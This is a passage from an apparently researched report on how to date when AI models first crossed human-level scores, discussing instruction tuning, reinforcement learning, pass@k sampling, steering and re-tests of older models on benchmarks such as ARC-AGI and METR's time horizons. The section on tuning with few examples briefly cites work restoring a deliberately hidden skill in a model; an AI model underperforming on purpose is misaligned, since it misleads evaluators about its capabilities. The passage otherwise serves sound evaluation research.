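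Fu and colleagues suspect that training on code produced the ability to reason in steps, because they see writing a program as similar to solving a problem one step at a time. OpenAI's first code model was trained on 159 gigabytes of data, about 28% of the size of the original GPT-3's training data, which is much more than a light adjustment. They also point out that PaLM, which was trained on code, could reason in steps, while text-davinci-001, which presumably had no extra training on code, did so poorly.

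They admit that these are only correlations, and they are wrong that the original GPT-3 couldn't do chain-of-thought reasoning. Kojima and colleagues' results show that it gained 36 points from such reasoning. They had made the same claim about text-davinci-001 and corrected it after another researcher objected. Training on code may still explain why the later models gained so much more, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because OpenAI also changed the text and probably the amount of training when it added code.

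Fu and colleagues also argue that instruction tuning brings out existing abilities rather than creating new ones, because it uses so little data. OpenAI reported using about 77,000 examples for its instruction tuning, and Google's tuning of one PaLM model took only 0.4% of the computing power of its pretraining. According to OpenAI's documentation, it tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had written and answers from its own models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. People often assume that it used reinforcement learning instead. This tuning method gives the argument some further support, because a model that imitates its own best answers mostly learns to give them more often.

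However, the model could have learned something new from the human-written answers, and the small amount of data doesn't prove that it learned little. Even if the argument is right, it only shows that the ability was already in the model OpenAI tuned, which for text-davinci-002 was code-davinci-002. It isn't evidence that the 2020 model had the same ability.

### FLAN, and what tuning does to small models

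Google ran a much cleaner experiment, because its researchers had one base model and tuned it themselves. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took the pretrained version of LaMDA 137B and trained it on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They called the result FLAN.

To check that the model hadn't simply learned the tasks in the tests, they sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task, tuned the model on all but one group, and tested it on the one left out. A model tested on translation, for example, had been tuned without any translation tasks.

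FLAN's instruction tuning used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), about one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining collection. Yet without any examples in the prompt, FLAN generally beat the base model, and it outscored the original GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

FLAN without examples also generally matched or beat the base model with examples. Where the two were about equal, the base model could already do the task and only needed to be shown what the tester wanted. Where FLAN was clearly better, the tuning may have added ability, or the examples may not have brought out everything the base model knew.

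Instruction tuning helped less when the instruction added no information. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. Many of these tests require the model to finish a sentence, which pretraining already teaches, so the base model needed no help to understand the task.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues repeated the experiment on models of five sizes. Tuning substantially improved performance on unseen tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. One possible explanation they give is that learning about 40 tuning tasks used up the smaller models' whole capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general.

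This result makes it harder to defend a date like March 2020 for Alder, the small early model in the invented timeline, by arguing that Alder would have passed if its developer had tuned it. A tuning method of the period could easily have lowered its score. The result is specific to this method, however, since smaller T5 models did learn to follow instructions. It also concerns ordinary prompts, so it can't show that tuning makes chain-of-thought prompting work.

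### Agents built on GPT-4

In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, measured two kinds of improvement on its own set of agent tasks. An agent here is a model in a scaffold that lets it carry out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, the further training after pretraining, added 26 percentage points to the agents' performance. METR's own improvements to the agents then added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

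If those figures are typical, most of what an outsider sees in a new model comes from training the developer did after pretraining. An agent that passes a human level by a few points might then have crossed it because of that training. Dating such a crossing to the end of pretraining would credit the base model with about 26 points it did not score.

It's risky to generalise from one model and one set of tasks, though. The 8-point gain is what one group, METR, achieved in limited time, and a better scaffold might have added much more. The gain wasn't statistically significant, so the data were compatible with no improvement, but they may also have been compatible with one much larger than 8 points. The 26 points also cover everything OpenAI did in post-training, so METR's measurement can't separate instruction following from new skills. A base model often fails as an agent because it doesn't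 keep to the format the scaffold expects, and some of the 26 points may come from fixing that.

So the comparison shows that the state of a model's tuning is too important to leave out when dating a crossing, though it doesn't show that scaffolds matter less than training in general.

### The date that this evidence supports

The safest rule is to date a crossing to when the tuned checkpoint that passed finished training, unless someone shows that the base model reaches the same level. The tuned checkpoint is the default because its weights produced the score.

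"Reaches the same level" should mean that the base model passes the same human level on the same test, using the reasonable prompt that works best for it. Giving both models the same prompt can be unfair. A tester who used only "Let's think step by step" would credit text-davinci-001's tuning with almost 30 points, most of which davinci could have gained from worked examples.

Suppose the human level on MultiArith were 85%. Text-davinci-002 passes it with worked examples. Dating the crossing to before the end of that model's training would require testing code-davinci-002 with the same examples. From what Fu and colleagues report, code-davinci-002 would probably pass, but this would move the date by months at most, since its training data also ran into 2021. Kojima and colleagues tested davinci, the 2020 model, and it scored 44.3%. Dating the crossing to 2020 would therefore require a prompt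 that adds another 41 points without revealing the method.

The rule favours late dates, because developers often keep their base models private and outsiders can't test them. A historian can deal with this by giving a range. The end of the tuned checkpoint's training is the latest date the capability could have appeared in those weights, and the end of the base model's pretraining is a possible earlier date that no one has confirmed.

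The rule does not change the date of the sports crossing. PaLM was a base model, with no instruction tuning, when it scored 95.4% and beat the unaided enthusiast.

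## Testing whether a tuned ability was already in the base model

Researchers can sometimes test directly whether a base model reaches the human level that its tuned version passed, because several developers publish the weights of both.

Most of the tests so far concern *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and the training makes answers like the right ones more likely. GRPO, a standard method, gives every answer an *advantage*, which compares its reward *r* (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with the rest of the group:

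advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. So it is plausible that this training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though practice on problems the model can solve might still help it with ones it can't.

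There are four main ways to check:

| Test | What the tester does to the base model | Positive result | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Draws many answers to each problem | At least one answer is right | Lucky guesses, and right answers that nobody could pick out |
| Altered sampling | Changes the rule for choosing tokens | A single answer is right about as often as the tuned model's | Extra computation, or settings chosen to suit the test |
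| Tuning on very few examples | Trains it briefly on a handful of solutions | Its score jumps on different problems | The solutions may teach the method |
| Steering | Adds a fixed pattern to its internal activity | Its score jumps with no change to the weights | The pattern may come from a model that already has the skill |

### Drawing many answers

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time it tries. The chance that all of *k* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

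pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of *k* from the *n* would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 3 of 256 samples are correct, for example, the estimate of pass@64 is 58%.

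Success at *k* = 100 doesn't mean that the model can answer the question as a person would. With *p* = 0.01, a hundred samples contain on average one right answer and 99 wrong ones. Picking one at random gives the right answer 1% of the time, and a majority vote will usually choose a common mistake. The researcher identifies the right answer by using the answer key, which a person taking the test isn't allowed to see.

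A real *verifier*, such as a program that checks proofs, would solve this problem, but the comparison would then be fair only if the human had the same verifier and a similar chance to retry.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, with no worked examples.

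The trained versions did much better on the first attempt, but the base models tended to catch up and then overtake them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its progress on 821 hard competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, which they had kept out of the training:

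| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The curves can cross because training may make a model more likely to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training raises that rate to 90% on six of them and drops it to zero on the other four. The score with one attempt per problem rises from 5% to 54%, but the score with 100 attempts per problem falls from 99% to 60%.

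The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 given enough attempts. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Guessing is a serious concern with the AIME results because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes get right without any working, which left 18. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these problems, and for five of the six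 that could be judged clearly, at least one of its solutions was sound. A similar check on the hardest GSM8K problems found sound working for 24 out of 25. These checks cover few problems, but the programming results support the same conclusion, since a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of program tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind adds no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model sets the limit. Their own figures support a slightly weaker claim, that the training added very little at 256 attempts but didn't always lower the score. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, three of the models scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts, level with the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, an easier set, all six scored slightly higher than the base model.

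The programming and image experiments also started from models that had already been instruction-tuned. They show what reinforcement learning added to those models, but they can't support dating an ability to the end of pretraining.

Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tried. There is therefore less reason to backdate a distilled model's crossing to its base model.

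### Problems that only the trained model solved

Results on factual recall agree with those of Yue and colleagues. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions and finds that the gap between them narrows steadily as the number of attempts approaches 256. Training seems to have made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already held.

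Other studies find the opposite pattern. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that use tools. In one category of tasks, the base agent scored slightly higher with one attempt (36.3% to 33.5%), but the trained agent scored higher with 64 attempts (81% to 77%). *KARL* (2026) tested agents that search for information and reports that a trained agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen.

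Both studies treat this as evidence that training created new abilities, but they sampled too few attempts to show that. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts and a 53% chance of failing all 64.

*AuXSpec* (2026) tests a model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do, and allows more attempts per problem. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. This is a clear exception to the pattern in Yue and colleagues' results. However, the starting model had already been through supervised tuning, so the comparison doesn't show what pretraining alone had produced.

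Longer training may also matter. The 2025 ProRL study reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve problems that their base models failed even with extensive sampling. In such cases it is hard to tell whether an ability was missing or only very rare, because nobody knows everything the base model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented language.

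The language has rules for shortening strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single applications of such rules. It then had to reduce long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens, and got a reward only when its answer ended correctly. On the harder problems, writing out the solution one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit.

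After long training, the model began to merge steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These overtook ordinary steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed the change. The pretrained model had solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

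This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the pretrained model practically never uses. But the token limit contributed to the gap. The pretrained model had learned the individual rules, and with more tokens it might have solved some of the hard problems slowly. To date a crossing on a test where people can use as much paper as they like, evaluators should give the base model a generous token limit too.

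Longer training can't be the whole explanation either, because the longer Yue and colleagues trained their model, the fewer problems it solved when given 256 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning may simply have more to add on tasks made of short steps that a model can combine.

### When better steps look like a new ability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains how both sides could be partly right. If a problem takes five independent steps, training that raises a model's accuracy on each step from 30% to 70% raises its chance of solving the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. The training only improved skills the model already had, but the model now sometimes solves a problem it almost never solved before.

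The researchers tested this with invented kinds of algebra, such as combining the settings of a simplified code machine. They trained models on single operations only and tested them on problems with two to five. Of the problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, training moved 22.6% to a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average for that group was about 60%. The training data contained no problems with several steps, so the models can't have memorised how to do them. (Most of the starting models were instruction-tuned, which again limits what this says about pretraining.)

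The study counts a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. Zero successes in 128 attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 2.3%. The model in the five-step example would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. One research group could therefore report that the ability was absent and another that it was present, even though both tested the same weights and made no mistakes.

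A claim that an ability was already in the base model should therefore state how many attempts the model was allowed. Qwen2.5-7B could solve 69.1% of the Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt matched the answer key. That ability dates from the end of the base model's training, but it isn't yet a human-level crossing. Suppose a person solves 20% of these problems with one answer each. The base model falls short of that level with 10.2% on one attempt, even though its 256 attempts together solve more than three times as many problems as the person did. After 450 steps of further training, the model passes the person with 28.3%. The crossing belongs to this trained checkpoint unless somebody finds a way to get the base model's correct answers out without the key.

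### Getting one better answer from the base model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method called *power sampling*, which relies only on the probabilities the base model gives to its answers. If the model would ordinarily write an answer with probability *p*, power sampling aims to choose it with probability proportional to *p*⁴, which strongly favours answers that were already likely.

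Power sampling differs from lowering the *temperature*, a setting that favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first beginning has a 40% chance and leads to only one ending. The second has a 60% chance but splits evenly between two endings, so each complete answer has a 30% chance. The most likely answer therefore uses the first beginning. Power sampling chooses that beginning 61% of the time, but a low temperature of equivalent strength chooses it only 16% of the time, because it favours the more likely first token without accounting for the later split.

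No one can list every possible answer, so the program approximates. It lets the model write 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities. It repeats the rewriting ten times and then moves on to the next 192 tokens. For an answer of average length, Karan and Du estimate that this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per question, were:

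| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After training with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, the training added 29 points, and power sampling recovered 25 of them without training or an answer key. Lowering the temperature alone recovered about 19 of those points. Power sampling also beat the trained model on programming, but the training had used only mathematics problems.

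Karan and Du also tested Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in Yue and colleagues' study. Its MATH500 score on a single answer varied widely with who ran it and how. Yue and colleagues reported 34.5%, while Karan and Du got 49.8% with ordinary sampling, 62.8% with a low temperature and 70.6% with power sampling. The trained versions scored about 74% in both studies. Much of the apparent effect of training in Yue and colleagues' study therefore disappears when someone runs the base model well.

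This test can support backdating because the base model gives one answer, as a person would. If the human level on MATH500 were 60%, Qwen2.5-7B would reach it with a low temperature, a setting available to anyone who could run the model. If the level were 65%, the model would need power sampling, and a historian would have to decide whether a program that uses nine times as much computation is still an ordinary way to run a model. If the level were 73%, only the trained version would reach it, and the crossing would be credited to that version.

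A positive result also gives little evidence about which part of the base model's training produced the ability. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that some developers add a *mid-training* stage with reasoning and question-answering data, which they count as part of pretraining. For such a model, the test supports a date no earlier than the end of mid-training.

### Tuning on a handful of examples

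A large improvement from a few examples suggests that the base model already had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues, for instance, restored a deliberately hidden skill with a single demonstration. But Cai and colleagues show that a few examples can also teach a model something new.

The researchers first sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find out which problems the model could solve. They then chose ten that it solved only after many attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it. A stronger "teacher" model wrote solutions to these twenty problems, and the researchers briefly trained the original model on them before applying reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the model's average score at 256 attempts on three mathematics tests was 9.8 points higher than before training. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

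Repeated sampling suggests that, after three rounds of training on twenty solutions each, the students could solve nearly a tenth more of the problems than before within the same budget. The small number of examples therefore doesn't establish that the training only brought out an existing ability. The teacher's solutions were also unusually rich, since the prompt asked for several approaches, explicit self-checks and a clear logical outline.

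It therefore matters who wrote the examples. A cleaner test would train the base model only on correct answers it had produced itself. These bring in no outside method, though an answer key is still needed to select them. Abdulsalam and colleagues tried this with their small model. It improved faster at first than under reinforcement learning and then stopped improving, as one would expect if the training mostly strengthened solutions that the model already produced sometimes.

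### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering avoids changing the weights at all, but it too can smuggle in a skill if the added pattern comes from a more capable model. That was the difficulty with moving a chain-of-thought pattern from Qwen1.5-14B to the 7-billion-parameter version. Balasubramanian and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, and their results for Google's gemma-2 models are much harder to explain away:

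| Model | Direct prompt, GSM8K | Chain-of-thought prompt | Direct prompt, with the other model's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2B | 5.8% | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| gemma-2-9B | 3.0% | 66.6% | 60.1% |

The pattern that raised the larger model from 3.0% to 60.1% came from the smaller model, which scored only 13.3% even when it wrote out its steps. A model that fails most of these problems couldn't have supplied the skill to solve 60% of them, so the skill must already have been in the larger model's weights. The pattern only got the larger model to work in steps, as the chain-of-thought prompt also did.

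The smaller model gained less than 4 points from the larger one's pattern. This is consistent with its poor score under chain-of-thought prompting and suggests that it lacked the skill. But a failure to steer a model is weak evidence by itself, because the translation between two models' internal activity may be poor.

The experiments on more advanced mathematics are less clear. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its post-trained version and added the resulting pattern to Qwen3-14B-Base. The larger base model's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems, rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by its post-trained version. The pattern came from a different set of mathematics problems, so it can't have contained the answers.

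But the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model behind the pattern scored 75.6%, higher than anything the larger model achieved, so the pattern could have carried over part of a skill that post-training created. The larger post-trained model also, oddly, scored below the smaller one, which makes it a poor standard to beat. If the human level on this test were 70%, the steered base model would exceed it, but the case for dating the crossing to Qwen3-14B-Base would be much stronger if the pattern had come from a model that couldn't reach that level itself.

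## Running old models with new methods

The most direct way to test a backdated crossing is to run the old weights with the later technique and score the result against the same human baseline. For Alder, the small model of March 2020 in the invented timeline, this means testing whether it scores above 80 with the chain-of-thought prompt of June 2022.

If Alder passes, the crossing moves back to March 2020. If it fails, the tester learns only that this technique isn't enough, since a better one may be found later. Before trying the new prompt, the tester should try to reproduce an old score with the old one. If Alder once scored 40 and now scores 30 with the same prompt, something else in the set-up has changed, and that change will distort the measured effect of the new prompt.

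### What gets in the way

The old model is often unavailable. Companies withdraw old models from their online services, and Google never published the weights of LaMDA or PaLM. When METR (2026) re-measured its series of AI agents in January 2026, it covered only 14 of the 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A tester can use a substitute of similar size and training, but the result is only indirect evidence about the original.

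The new prompt may also be too long for an old model. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that gives a model between 30,000 and 80,000 tokens to read at once. The original GPT-3 could read only 2,048. A tester could shorten the prompt, but would then be testing a different technique. If a crossing needs 30,000 tokens, GPT-3 couldn't have made it, and its short context window is a good reason not to backdate the crossing.

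Scaffolds cause a subtler problem because people build them for the models available at the time. METR left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of its new measurements partly because testing them would have required major changes to the scaffold that lets a model call tools. A tester who makes such changes is partly writing a new scaffold, so the old model's score will depend on how well the tester writes it.

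Even recent models can work poorly with a particular scaffold. When METR (2026) ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's own programming scaffold, the model sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with a simple scaffold called ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with a more elaborate one called Triframe. Giving every model the same scaffold is therefore not always fair.

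Old weights can't contain test questions written after their training, so the risk of leaks comes from the newer parts of a re-test. A stand-in model, or a newer model that selects answers inside the scaffold, may have trained on the questions. The scaffold's developer may also have tuned it on published questions. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reports leading scores only on hidden tasks, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

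It can be hard to tell whether test tasks have leaked into a model's training data. METR (2026) recalculated its results without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. For most models, the length of task they could complete half the time stayed within 5 to 10% of the original figure, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Someone who saw only the two totals might reasonably have suspected a leak, but METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is strong on similar tasks elsewhere.

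The human baseline may have been measured under different conditions from the model's new run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR hires generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, but most older baselines weren't designed for later techniques. If a new scaffold gives the model a calculator and the people in the original study had none, the tester should either remove the calculator or test people again with one.

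### The sports test

For the best-known crossing by chain-of-thought prompting, much of the re-testing has already happened. Wei and colleagues gave the sports test to 14 models, with and without worked reasoning in the examples. With ordinary examples, none of them reached the enthusiast's 84%. With worked reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 passed as well as LaMDA 137B and the two larger PaLM models, and it had the highest score of all:

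| Model | Ordinary examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 71.7% | 98.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| LaMDA (8 billion) | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion, instruction-tuned) | 0.0% | 4.4% |

OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by tuning code-davinci-002, yet the tuned model scored 16 points lower, just below the enthusiast's score. A historian who re-tested only the tuned model would have wrongly concluded that the base model couldn't pass. The tuned model also scored lower on MultiArith, with 91.7% to the base model's 96.2% when both were given worked examples. If the human level on that test were 85%, the crossing could be backdated to the base model.

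The 0.0% in the last row can't measure what the model knew about sport, because guessing on a yes-or-no test gives about 50%. The model probably didn't answer in a form the scoring program could read. A re-test that fixed only this problem could raise the score by 50 points without revealing any knowledge of sport.

Code-davinci-002 may have scored high partly because it saw the test's answers in training. BIG-bench, the collection that includes the sports test, was on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2021, and OpenAI trained the model partly on code. But memorised answers should also have helped when the prompt's examples didn't include reasoning, and the model got only 71.7% with those. Memory alone can't easily explain the 27-point gain from writing out the reasoning.

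The demonstration dates from around spring 2022, since Google published its PaLM paper that April, and Wei and colleagues compared their results with the leaderboards of 5 May. OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 on data from before the last quarter of 2021, so training probably ended late that year or early the next. The earliest defensible date for the crossing is therefore about the end of 2021, and the elicitation lag is roughly half a year at most.

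LaMDA 137B might justify a slightly earlier date, because a pretrained version existed by 2021, when Google researchers tuned it to make FLAN. But LaMDA beat the enthusiast by only 1.8 points, and only when prompted with one of three authors' worked examples. Reordering those examples changed its score by about as much, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If a better-informed fan had set the human level at 90%, LaMDA would have fallen short, while code-davinci-002 and the two larger PaLM models would still have passed.

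### Land's system on ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. The average human score is usually given as 60%. Land, an independent researcher, built a system that scored 72.9% on the hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026.

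The system works in two stages:

1. Three existing models write up to 29 answers to the puzzle. Some answers start from the grids as text, some from a picture of them, and some are computer programs that transform one grid into the other.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 read all the answers together with the reasoning behind them. Each picks its best two, which get two points and one point. The two grids with the most points become the final guesses.

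The system submits two guesses, as the human testers did, and chooses them without an answer key. This makes the comparison with people much fairer than one based on pass@29, although the system costs about $39 per puzzle.

| Model | Released | Answers it writes (out of 29) | Best score without Land's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 7 | 45.1%, in its Deep Think version |
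| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 1 | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 21 | 52.9% (54.2% for the Pro version, which Land didn't use) |

None of these models had reached the human average of 60% unaided. Land's abstract lists 54.0% as Gemini 3 Pro's standalone score, but the paper's leaderboard table attributes that score to a different scaffold, built by the company Poetiq. The best unaided score was 54.2%, with a standard error of about 4.5 points because the test has only 120 puzzles, so chance could explain the shortfall. Land's 72.9% is about three standard errors above the human average, so the crossing itself is unlikely to be due to chance.

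On the public puzzles, the judging stage of Land's scaffold solved only 7 more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote over the same answers would have, a gain of about 4 percentage points. If the difference is similar on the hidden puzzles, a majority vote would still have passed 60%. Researchers had published majority voting for language models by 2022. The prompts contained no solutions, although Land had tuned the system as a whole on the public puzzles. As soon as these models existed, anyone could therefore probably have reached the human level by running them many times and taking a majority vote.

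The crossing can't be backdated to November 2025, when the other two models came out, because GPT-5.2 wrote most of the answers and did all the judging. The earliest date that outsiders can defend is 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, though the model's training must have ended somewhat earlier. Land submitted the system on 15 December, four days after the release, and the result was announced 50 days later. Most of the apparent elicitation lag was the time it took to test the system and publish the result.

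Dating the crossing to before GPT-5.2 would require re-testing earlier models. Land developed the main ideas on such models in the autumn of 2025 and has published the code, so someone could run the system with them while they are still available. The earlier models might do better than expected, because Land's official run took place under poor conditions. OpenAI's privacy mode disabled the tools that let GPT-5.2 test and improve its programs, and OpenAI's service was unreliable at the time.

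The choice of human level matters here too. Land also reports 100% for a human panel, far above the system's score. But between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The panel's score is perfect because of how ARC Prize chose the puzzles, and no individual is known to have scored that well.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a best score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, and scores better by using fewer actions.

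In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning behind each move and summarises long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models. The 99.9% figure comes from OpenAI's launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

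A re-test of an older model shows that the harness can't deserve all the credit. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported running GPT-5.6 Sol with much the same two features:

| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept and long conversations summarised | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Public |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | Hidden |

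The comparison is only rough because OpenAI ran the Sol tests itself and the games differ between the two rows. The features added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Moving from Sol to the newer Astra added even more. On the hidden games with the official harness, Sol scored 7.8%, 55 points below Astra.

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things, and it plans to report Astra's scores on both. The Standard harness gives models from different companies the same simple interface, so it is useful for ranking them. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its official scores on these grounds when OpenAI published its results for Sol.

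The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. A person who plays one of these games remembers why they made the last move, and the Provider Adapter gives the model a similar memory without telling it anything about the game, though its record is more complete than a person's memory. OpenAI also trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in its products. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs, but warns that those results aren't comparable with its human tests because the people had no such tools.

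Whether the choice of harness affects the crossing depends on where the human level is set. A score of 100% means roughly matching ARC Prize's baseline for each level of a game, which is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. This standard is demanding because it excludes players who gave up. OpenAI estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

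If 48% is the human level, Astra passes with both harnesses, and the dispute about its score doesn't affect the date. If the human level is the baseline itself, Astra reaches it only with the Provider Adapter. With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

The demonstration date is 3 September 2026, when *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both scores. OpenAI began releasing Astra the same day, so the crossing can be backdated only to the end of Astra's training, the date of which is unannounced. It shouldn't be moved to Sol, which scored 38.3% even with the better settings. Models older than Sol look less promising. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the hidden games. But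 GPT-5.5 might do considerably better if run with the features that tripled Sol's score.

### METR's re-measured series

METR has re-measured a whole historical series of models. Its *time horizon* metric is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR published the method in March 2025, but the series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so the early points come from giving old models newer tasks. METR plots each result at the model's release date, so the series already backdates every point.

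To find a horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%.

In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the tasks and the software that runs the agents. The set of tasks grew from 170 to 228, and METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Some estimates moved a lot:

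| Model | Old estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
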